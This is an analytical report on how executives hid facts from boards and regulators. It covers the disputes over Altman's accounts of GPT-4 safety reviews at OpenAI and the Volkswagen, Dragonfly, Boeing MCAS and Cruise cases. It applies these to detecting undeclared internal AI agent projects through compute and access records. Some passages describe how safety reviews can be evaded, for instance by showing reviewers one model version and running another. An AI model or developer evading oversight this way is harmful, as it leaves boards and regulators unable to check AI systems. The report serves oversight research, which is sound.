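According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Musk's lawyers later contended that Altman also held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies, including the fusion developer Helion Energy and the chip maker Cerebras, that have since struck multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Those deals could create a conflict of interest even if Altman had disclosed every stake, because disclosure only lets the directors deal with a conflict, for example by keeping the executive out of the decision.

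### The three GPT-4 features

According to Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the committee had approved only one.

This is the clearest discrepancy among the complaints because it can be checked by counting how many of the three features the committee had approved. It also mattered, because a director who heard that a feature was controversial would want to know whether the safety reviewers had accepted it. The weakness is in the sourcing. Toner knew what she had found, but the public account comes through a journalist, and neither the board minutes nor the committee's decisions are public.

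Even if Hagey's account is right, it doesn't explain why Altman got the number wrong. A subordinate could have misinformed him, or he could have treated an informal agreement as an approval. He could also have known that two approvals were missing and expected nobody to check. Messages from the days before the meeting would help show which of these happened, particularly any in which someone told him the status of the reviews.

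### The test in India

Microsoft gave users in India a version of GPT-4 through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described this at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Hagey adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the release.

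These are separate claims. Campbell made hers under oath, but her job was to think about the risks of advanced AI, and she may have learned about the test from colleagues. The claim that Altman stayed silent is secondhand. Microsoft carried out the deployment, so an investigator would first have to establish when Altman heard of it. He could have withheld the news from the directors only if he knew before they did.

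Campbell said the model itself did not present a huge risk. She objected because OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, so that people could rely on the safety process. That is a good reason to take even a harmless breach seriously. If a company excuses a skipped review whenever the product turns out to be safe, a team under pressure can always justify skipping one by predicting that its own product will be safe.

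OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. That was a fair point against Musk, but it is irrelevant to whether the Indian test went ahead without approval.

The missing review may not have been very rigorous. In her deposition, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to a live blog by Lopatto (2026). The safety board's approval was therefore limited evidence that a model was safe, but its review still gave people outside the product team a chance to object before the public got access.

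### GPT-4 Turbo

The strongest evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. In a video deposition played in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the events, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, that was true, she said no.

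Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel and would have known what the lawyers had decided. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". Peters reports that, to be safe, Murati made sure the model went through the safety board.

Murati's sworn testimony is firsthand evidence of what Altman and Kwon each told her. She was not present at any conversation between them, so she had no firsthand knowledge of what Kwon told Altman. Kwon might have said that a small update would probably not need a full review, and Altman might have taken that as a decision. Kwon's own account and any written advice would be the best evidence on that point. Even without them, Murati's testimony establishes that Altman relied on a legal exemption that, according to Kwon, did not exist in the form Altman described.

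Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. By Murati's account, Altman did make that false claim, but the model was not released without a review, because she sent it for one. Molo put his version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his opinion is not evidence that they were.

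Press reports of the trial have muddled the episode in other ways. An article carried by Sarkari Forms reports that Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that Altman had wrongly cited legal advice to exempt GPT-4 Turbo from review before its launch in India. The article seems to combine the Turbo episode with the earlier Bing test. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) repeats Murati's claim from The Verge's report, so it is not independent evidence. Counting articles that agree can overstate the evidence unless each is first traced back to its witness.

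Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her an interest in the outcome. But she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. When the directors dismissed him, she pressed them for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

For each of the five matters, a small number of internal records would answer most of what remains in doubt.

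| Matter | Best public evidence | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | Toner's interview (firsthand, unsworn); Zilis's testimony (firsthand, sworn) | Board papers and messages to directors before the launch |
| Startup Fund | Hagey's account (secondhand) | Ownership papers and Altman's declarations of interests |
| Three GPT-4 features | Hagey's account of what Toner found (secondhand) | Minutes of the board meeting and the safety committee's decisions |
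| Test in India | Campbell's testimony (sworn, possibly secondhand); Hagey on Altman's silence (secondhand) | Microsoft's deployment logs, the date of the review, and the first message informing Altman |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's testimony (firsthand, sworn) | Kwon's testimony, any written legal advice, and the safety board's file |

### How Sutskever put his memo together

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its leading scientists, also sat on the board. In 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. At the start of the memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. On 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever explained how he had assembled the memo.

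After Sutskever discussed his concerns with the independent directors, they asked him for supporting material. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether he had screenshots. Sutskever collected them and arranged them by theme, hoping to build a picture "from a large number of small pieces of evidence". He sent the resulting memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he found out about them. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

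By then Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he had thought it unfeasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He was therefore gathering evidence for a conclusion he had already reached. The evidence could still be true, but someone in that position is less likely to look for messages that contradict it.

Most of the screenshots in the memo, and possibly all of them, came from Murati. She supplied every one in the section on GPT-4 Turbo, titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about it. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board, and he admitted that he had only thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review. This part of the memo is therefore not independent of Murati's testimony.

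Some of the other claims had come through more people. Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, had told Murati of one allegation about Altman's previous job, and she had told Sutskever, who did not check it with Lightcap. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed what Murati told him. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that he now saw secondhand knowledge as an invitation to investigate further.

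Altman's defenders can reasonably say that the directors relied on a document whose author had verified very little of it. A genuine screenshot is still firsthand evidence of the messages it shows, whoever took it. But nearly all the screenshots came from one person, who chose which messages the directors saw and where each extract started and stopped. The board could have addressed this by getting the full conversations from the company's systems.

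Sutskever also described one episode in the memo from his own experience, without depending on Murati. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he regarded this as lying. OpenAI's lawyer seemed to doubt that it was, and a manager who tells two rivals what each wants to hear may be avoiding an argument rather than planning to deceive anyone.

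The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, including two senior staff members, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up, and he didn't recall the directors discussing it. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A short interview with Kwon might have given the directors firsthand evidence for their most serious claim about a safety review. Instead they dismissed a popular chief executive on grounds they could not explain in much detail. Murati, who had supplied much of the material, was among those who asked them for reasons.

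Like Sutskever, Dario Amodei kept notes at OpenAI, which he later left to co-found Anthropic. An investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, described memos by several OpenAI employees, including him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the journalists describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Having a second author makes the case less dependent on Murati. But Amodei and Sutskever both now run companies that compete with OpenAI, and many allegations can still come from a small group of people who talked to one another.

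### What WilmerHale found

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm had far better access than any journalist, examining more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, and the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

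Several findings favour Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond to their concerns, and Sutskever's deposition later supported much of this. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the board did not dismiss him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

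Other findings support the former directors, namely that they acted within their broad discretion when they dismissed Altman and that their public statement accurately recounted their decision and reasons. The second finding confirms that they dismissed him because they had stopped trusting him to be candid with them. It doesn't establish that they were right to stop trusting him, which would require findings on what he told them and whether it was true.

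The summary includes no such findings. It attributes the dismissal to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" without mentioning the Startup Fund, the three GPT-4 features, the test in India or GPT-4 Turbo. WilmerHale may well have examined each of them, since it looked at the issues people had raised with the former board. But the summary doesn't show whether the firm thought the allegations were false, exaggerated, or true but not serious enough to require a dismissal.

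The finding about product safety doesn't clear Altman of the claims about approvals. A director may have no particular fear of GPT-4 Turbo and still think it intolerable for the chief executive to give a false account of its safety review. Her concern would be about his candour, even though the account was of a safety process.

After Altman's dismissal, people speculated that the directors had acted out of fear of a technical advance, partly because of a reported staff letter about a research project called Q*. Toner denied this in her 2024 interview, and WilmerHale's finding supports her denial. Toner was the director who criticised Altman most openly, and the review ended in his favour, so their agreement makes a secret breakthrough a poor explanation for the dismissal.

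OpenAI was summarising a review that its own board had commissioned, and it had an interest in ending the affair. When asked, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors on the special committee. The new board also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Such changes need not imply an admission of past wrongdoing, but these two addressed ways the old board had struggled to get information.

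### Altman's answers and the trial

The trial of *Musk v. Altman* began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a commercial business, so the evidence about the former board was meant mainly to show that OpenAI's executives were dishonest. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

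Altman took the stand on 12 May and disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. When The Verge asked him on another occasion why the board had lost trust in him, he said the directors could answer that better.

Altman's answers are too general to resolve any of the five disputes, but it would be unfair to treat that as a confession. A witness mostly answers the questions lawyers ask, and Altman was defending himself against a claim about charitable assets. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers used the accounts of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his general credibility. An investigator would need to ask him narrower questions, such as which lawyer told him that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, when, and in what words, and who told him that the committee had approved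 all three features.

On 18 May the nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal.

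Both sides made too much of the verdict. The jury decided that Musk had known enough about the alleged breach to sue more than three years before he did. It did not decide whether Altman had been truthful with his directors. A ruling on the merits might not have settled that either, because a chief executive can mislead a board without misusing charitable assets, or vice versa.

The trial was poorly suited to examining the safety reviews. Law360 reported that the judge repeatedly stopped the parties from offering evidence or arguing at length about AI safety, and said the trial was not about whether AI harms humanity. For anyone studying concealment, the lasting value of the case is its sworn testimony, which the dismissal does not affect.

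### Launches, approvals and interests

None of the five matters involves a whole agent project that executives kept secret. ChatGPT was a public product, and the safety complaints concern versions or features of GPT-4, a model the directors knew about. The Startup Fund was a financial interest. Citing the dispute as proof that an AI company has already hidden a dangerous system from its board goes further than any of the witnesses did.

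The evidence supports the conclusion that directors and a senior executive could not safely rely on what Altman, the chief executive, told them about approvals. I would put the GPT-4 Turbo episode first as evidence of this, then the three features, if Hagey's account is accurate. In both cases the listener had a right to the information and the fact was material, which meets two of the three conditions for concealment. The public evidence doesn't establish the third, intent. Several former colleagues with different interests concluded that Altman was deliberately deceptive, which is a reason to investigate but can't replace evidence about what he knew when he spoke.

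Murati and Toner found these two discrepancies by checking the claims directly. Murati asked the lawyer who had supposedly given the exemption, and Toner asked for proof of the approvals. These checks required access to the lawyer or the documents, but no technical expertise or special powers. Murati also checked early enough that she could still send the model to review.

A director can make such a check only when there is a claim to verify. Altman had named an approver each time, so there was someone to ask. If executives never mention a project, a director has no approval to question and no reason to request a file, and would have to learn of the project from another record or from someone who worked on it.

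## How concealment worked and came out at Volkswagen, Google, Boeing and Cruise

Other industries have better-documented cases of people keeping technical facts from those entitled to know them. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to deceiving US regulators about its diesel cars, and Boeing admitted deceiving aviation officials about flight-control software. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, published a law firm's report on how it had briefed regulators after an accident. The evidence on Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, is weaker because most of it comes from staff who talked to journalists. But of the four cases, Dragonfly most resembles a hidden AI project, since Google never released it.

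### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen was preparing to sell a new diesel engine in the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants in exhaust gas, would take full effect with the 2007 models. The supervisors in charge of the engine realised they could not meet the limits and still build a car that enough people would want, so their engineers wrote software to cheat the emissions test. Volkswagen accepted this account as true in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*.

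US regulators measured emissions by running cars through a public sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Volkswagen's software detected that sequence and ran the car in a mode that met the limits during the test. On the road, the car used another mode and sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed. US law calls such software a defeat device.

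Manufacturers applying for a certificate had to describe and justify every device that altered the emission controls, so Volkswagen's application should have exposed the software. Its staff explained the engine in detail to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) but left the software out. The laboratory test was supposed to check the paperwork, but the software let a car recognise the test and pass it. An AI company could do much the same by giving its safety reviewers one version of a model and running another for its own work.

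Many people inside Volkswagen knew about the function, whose concept came from Audi. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that it was "pure" cycle-beating and could not go into the American project in that form. That autumn junior engineers, backed by their supervisors, took their objections to a supervisor in charge of engine development, who told them at a November meeting to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. After another contentious meeting in October 2007, that supervisor's successor also let the project continue. The engineers had done roughly what compliance training would advise, but their objections achieved nothing because the people who received them were responsible for the project.

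In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. In July they explained this separately to two senior supervisors, one in engine development and one responsible for quality and product safety. Both told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the software. The quality supervisor, whose department was supposed to find the cause of such failures, thus helped to hide the suspected cause. The engineers then refined the software so that it also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, which it doesn't do during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

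Outsiders exposed the scheme by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned the results of a West Virginia University study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. Two of the three vehicles tested, both Volkswagen diesels, had emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. The measurements did not rely on Volkswagen's figures, and anyone could buy the cars.

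The study revealed a discrepancy but not its cause, and regulators did not get an explanation for another 17 months. Volkswagen set up a task force to answer their questions, and its supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the results. CARB and the EPA asked increasingly specific questions, ran more tests and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script for continuing the deception at the next meeting. The following day an employee disobeyed them and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September.

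In January 2015 CARB refused to approve that year's new models with Audi's larger diesel engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi's staff falsely assured CARB on 24 March that they did not, and CARB approved the cars the next day. In November the EPA announced that it had found a defeat device in these cars too. Volkswagen denied it the same day, but 17 days later Audi admitted to three undisclosed devices and conceded that one was illegal. In July 2016 Audi conceded that parts of two undisclosed devices met the definition of a defeat device. CARB had asked the right question, but it accepted Audi's answer without an independent measurement to check it against.

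As Volkswagen prepared to confess, one of its lawyers told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what they had. Several of them took this as advice to delete files before the order arrived. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked an outside engineering company to delete its copies. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and disclosed the deletions.

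The plea agreement dates the conspiracy from May 2006 to November 2015. All the supervisors it describes ranked below the Management Board, so it does not establish what top executives knew. Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over roughly 590,000 cars, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Four former managers were convicted in Germany, according to the broadcaster DW's *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025). One of them, Jens Hadler, led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011 and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025).

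The final criminal trial, of six former executives and employees, opened in Braunschweig in November 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported. That was more than eleven years after the exposure, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026), and the court cases have now lasted longer than the scheme did.

### Google's Dragonfly

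Dragonfly would reportedly have blocked search terms the Chinese government disliked and tied people's searches to their phone numbers. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at Google, led the privacy review, according to MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*. The reviewers therefore knew the project existed, but executives allegedly withheld important information from them and tried to make their review a formality.

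Four people who had worked on Dragonfly told The Intercept (November 2018) that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, and other executives had shut members of the security and privacy team out of key meetings and tried to sideline a review that dealt with possible human rights abuses. One of the four, Zunger, was the first person directly involved to speak on the record. The reporter's notes, published as *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018), quote Zunger as saying that Beaumont wanted the review to be "pro forma" and to defer to his views of the product.

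In December The Intercept (2018) reported that the Dragonfly team had used search data from 265.com, a Chinese website that Google operates, without telling the privacy team. Of all the allegations about Dragonfly, this comes closest to meeting the conditions for a hidden project. The source of a product's data is material to a privacy review, and the claim is specific enough to check against access logs and the review file. It is harder to establish from press reports whether anyone left the fact out deliberately.

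Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, knew about the project, since Gallagher describes Beaumont as reporting to him directly on its progress. On 16 August 2018, two weeks after The Intercept revealed the project, Pichai told staff that the plan was "exploratory" and in its "early stages", according to The Intercept (2018). This does not answer the complaint that executives kept privacy reviewers out of meetings about a project already under review, though it would be a fair reply to a complaint that the review was unfinished, because reviewers often get the full details only as a launch approaches. Zunger had worked on Dragonfly for several months in 2017, so Google had kept it from the public and most of its staff since at least that year.

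Late in 2018 Google moved engineers off Dragonfly and said publicly that it had no current plans to launch it. Some employees doubted that the work had ended and looked for evidence. They counted about 500 changes to Dragonfly-related code in December and another 400 in January, according to The Verge, and found about 100 workers still grouped under the project's budget. Google called the speculation "wholly inaccurate" and said that no work was happening on Dragonfly. It also said that team members had moved to new projects (The Intercept, 2019).

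The employees had good reason to ask questions, but their figures do not prove that Google was lying. Engineers also change a project's code when they dismantle it, and a budget label can stay in use after the work ends. Anyone able to read the 900 changes could soon tell whether they added or removed features. The staff's method was still sound, because they compared an official statement with records that the company kept for other purposes.

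### Boeing and MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was new software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing did not tell airlines and pilots about it, according to OPB (2025). Boeing also gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) an inaccurate account of what the software could do.

Separate groups at the FAA, with different reporting lines, decided whether the 737 MAX was airworthy and how much training its pilots would need. The Aircraft Evaluation Group decided on training by comparing the MAX with the previous version of the 737. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* explains that Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the range of speeds in which the MCAS software could operate. The range mattered for training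 because it determined when a crew might have to deal with the software.

Boeing made its admission in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company meets certain conditions. In the agreement, the US Department of Justice described the offence as the conduct of the two pilots. Boeing stressed that the agreement was based on two former employees' intentional failure to inform the FAA group, according to Inside Defense. The pilots had no say in Boeing's admission, which was not a verdict on them. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, of fraud.

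Even if only two employees were responsible, Boeing had allowed them to control what a regulator understood about safety-critical software, with no one else checking what they said. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. A later agreement with the department also stated that Boeing had not sufficiently integrated its compliance programme with its safety and quality programmes.

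The training group's evaluation should have caught the misstatement, but the group depended on Boeing for its facts. Anyone could have tested the pilots' account by comparing what they told the group with the technical documents. An AI company may likewise describe the same agent separately to its board, its safety reviewers and a state agency, and each sees only the description it was given. An investigator who obtains all three can look for differences without first knowing the truth about the agent.

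Boeing's deception began before the FAA certified the 737 MAX and came out only after people had died. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Flying's *Boeing to Plead Guilty in DOJ 737 Max Crash Cases* reports that MCAS was implicated in both crashes.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion. It agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but a deal in May 2025 let it avoid prosecution. That November, a judge granted the government's request to drop the case while disagreeing with the decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Boeing itself never stood trial, and the evidence against it consists largely of its own admissions.

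### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Regulators needed to know about the dragging because it was an error by Cruise's software, separate from the collision the hit-and-run driver had caused.

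In several meetings with regulators, employees who knew that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian relied on a video to explain the accident, but technical difficulties stopped it playing properly, according to the summary of Cruise's later report in CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*. The full 45-second video showed the dragging. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise said it had tried to send all of it, but regulators received only part because of "internet connectivity issues".

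Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned the 195-page report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, according to Smart Cities Dive. The firm found no intentional deception, SiliconANGLE reported in *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). But it found that executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators, Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*. General Motors blamed poor leadership.

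The attempt to show the whole video is evidence in the employees' favour, since people who want to hide an event do not usually try to show a video of it. But once the video had failed, anyone in the room who knew about the dragging could have described it in one sentence. Someone who started the meeting intending to disclose everything could still have decided during it to say nothing, so it matters when each employee realised that the officials had not seen the dragging, and what that employee did next.

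Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent also deserves some caution. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not describe those at General Motors. The finding does not bind prosecutors, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened their own investigations.

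Smith also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to the federal road safety agency. The agency had the fact in writing about a month after the accident, so the omission lasted much less time than the deceptions at Volkswagen and Boeing. California's regulators suspended Cruise's permits. The company stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior leaders resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

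An agency could have learned about the dragging without anyone at Cruise mentioning it, simply by insisting on its own copy of the complete video and watching it to the end.

Press coverage of this case may be unreliable. Luu, who took detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, read five news stories about it and thought four of the writers had probably not read the report. The stories also disagree about who hired the firm. Electrek names General Motors, Welch says Cruise paid, and Smart Cities Dive says both companies commissioned the work.

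### How much fraud goes undetected

These four cases cannot show how often concealment succeeds, because only failed concealments could be included. Economists who study corporate fraud have the same problem. Dyck, Morse and Zingales got around it in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* by using the 2002 collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the scandal at its client Enron.

Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and came under extra scrutiny, whether or not anyone suspected them of anything. This made frauds already under way there more likely to come out. Dyck and his colleagues could therefore compare how often frauds surfaced at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

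Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud and *d* the share of frauds that come to light in normal times. The rate of known fraud at ordinary companies is then *f* × *d*. If fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, their rate of known fraud would be *f*, and dividing the ordinary rate by theirs would give *d*. In round numbers, if 33 in every 1,000 ordinary companies had a known fraud, compared with 100 in every 1,000 former Andersen clients, *d* would be 33/100, or about a third.

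Dyck and colleagues estimate that a third of corporate frauds come to light and that about 10% of large publicly traded companies commit securities fraud in any year. An earlier draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was engaged in fraud between 1996 and 2004. *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2021) gives estimates of a third and 11%, with an annual cost of 1.7% of the companies' equity value. In every version, most fraud goes undetected.

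The definition of fraud makes a bigger difference. According to Starling Insights' *How Common is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same study estimates that 41% of public companies materially misstate their accounts, about four times the 10% figure for securities fraud. Many of those misstatements may be mistakes. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* supports the 10% figure by citing earlier research, but 10% is at the bottom of that research's range of 10% to 18%.

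Andersen's clients may not have been typical, since a lax auditor could have attracted or tolerated dishonest companies. If fraud was twice as common among them as elsewhere, the same data would imply that two-thirds of frauds normally come to light, instead of one-third.

Other weaknesses push the estimate the opposite way. New auditors do not find every fraud, and if they exposed only half of the frauds at their new clients, the normal detection rate would be a sixth. Dyck and his colleagues call their figure a lower bound on the undetected share partly for this reason. The scandals of those years probably also made auditors and investors more suspicious of companies that Andersen had never audited. That would raise detection in the comparison group and make the normal detection rate look higher than it was.

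The 10% estimate shouldn't be applied to AI companies, because it describes securities fraud at large American companies, mostly two decades ago, and an AI company can hide a project from its board without misleading investors. But a clean record is weak evidence for them too. On these estimates, 100 of 1,000 large companies commit fraud and 33 of them get caught. That leaves 67 undetected frauds among the 967 companies with no known fraud, so learning that a company has no known fraud lowers the probability of fraud only from 10% to about 7%.

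The Andersen study also suggests how to read the evidence about OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI executives to testify and produce documents, and no other leading AI developer has faced comparable scrutiny of its dealings with its board. The public therefore knows more about what happened at OpenAI, much as it learned more about Andersen's clients, but this doesn't mean OpenAI had more to hide than its competitors.

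### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

| | Volkswagen | Google (Dragonfly) | Boeing | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | Software that recognised emissions tests | Reportedly, the use of 265.com search data | The range of speeds at which MCAS could operate | The car had dragged the pedestrian |
| Who knew | Engineers and senior supervisors | The project's leaders and some staff | Two technical pilots, by Boeing's admission | Employees who briefed regulators |
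| Who was kept out | US regulators and customers | Privacy and security reviewers, reportedly | The FAA group that set pilot training | Regulators, until they had the full facts |
| Control that should have caught it | Certification papers and laboratory tests | The privacy review | The FAA's training evaluation | Incident briefings and the full video |
| How long it lasted | About nine years | Unclear; the project itself was secret from at least 2017 to August 2018 | From before certification until after the first crash | Up to about a month for the federal road safety agency |
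| What exposed it | Road tests, then an employee who disobeyed orders | Staff and the press | Scrutiny after fatal crashes | The full video and Cruise's later reporting |
| Quality of the evidence | Guilty plea with agreed facts | Press reports; Google disputes that work continued | Company's admissions; a jury acquitted one of the pilots | Report commissioned by the company and its owner |

At Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise, the hidden fact concerned a machine that the public used or met on the street. Researchers could drive a Volkswagen with measuring equipment on board. The 737 MAX crashed, and a Cruise car injured someone in San Francisco and recorded the incident. Accounting fraud often escapes notice, but it leaves false figures or missing money that a new auditor can find. An AI agent that works only inside its developer's business may leave no defective product and no loss. If it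 speeds up research, the company's results will improve, which is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

Regulators also had more power over the car and aircraft makers than they have over AI developers. Volkswagen needed a certificate for each year's models, and it confessed soon after CARB and the EPA threatened to withhold one. California does not require companies to get approval before using an AI model internally, and New York's registration rule, which takes effect in January, will not require it either. A regulator that received evasive answers about an internal agent could investigate or sue, but it could not withhold approval of next year's version.

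Volkswagen's scheme lasted for about nine years, even though engineers objected at the beginning and about 40 people deleted documents at the end. This is a strong counterexample to the argument that a large secret project could not last because someone would talk. Regulators already had the road tests and were asking precise questions when an employee told them about the scheme. A hidden agent project might need fewer people than Volkswagen's, since agents could do some of the work, and its staff might see nothing wrong in what looks like ordinary research.

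These four cases also leave out most of the attempts that someone stopped early, just as they leave out successful concealments. Mira Murati's check on GPT-4 Turbo took one conversation with a lawyer and became public only because of a lawsuit over something else. If a privacy reviewer at another company asks for the source of some data, gets it and blocks its use, no newspaper will report it. Routine checks inside companies may therefore work much better than these cases suggest.

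Of the four cases, Google's Dragonfly is the best guide to an unreleased agent, although its evidence is the weakest. No customer had used it and nobody had been hurt, so outsiders had nothing to test. Employees who doubted Google's statements examined the code changes and the budget. A hidden agent project would leave similar traces, and its managers would also have to obtain computing capacity and access permissions.

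## Finding undeclared projects through compute, spending and access records

An agent project needs chips, a model, permission to reach other systems, and money, and each of these leaves a record. The people who keep the records usually have no part in the project and keep them for other reasons, such as settling a bill or stopping a cluster from overloading. Google's employees had only a few such records to test what the company said about Dragonfly, but an investigator with proper access can check a whole company without first suspecting a particular project.

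### The traces and who keeps them

Compute, or processing capacity, is the best place to start because every AI project needs it. Frontier companies probably already track it meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training a model, takes months of planning and needs reserved hardware. Finding a concealed project depends on sorting the recorded hours by use, which is harder than recording them, because an agent doing unreported research and an agent answering approved coding questions both show up as internal use of a model.

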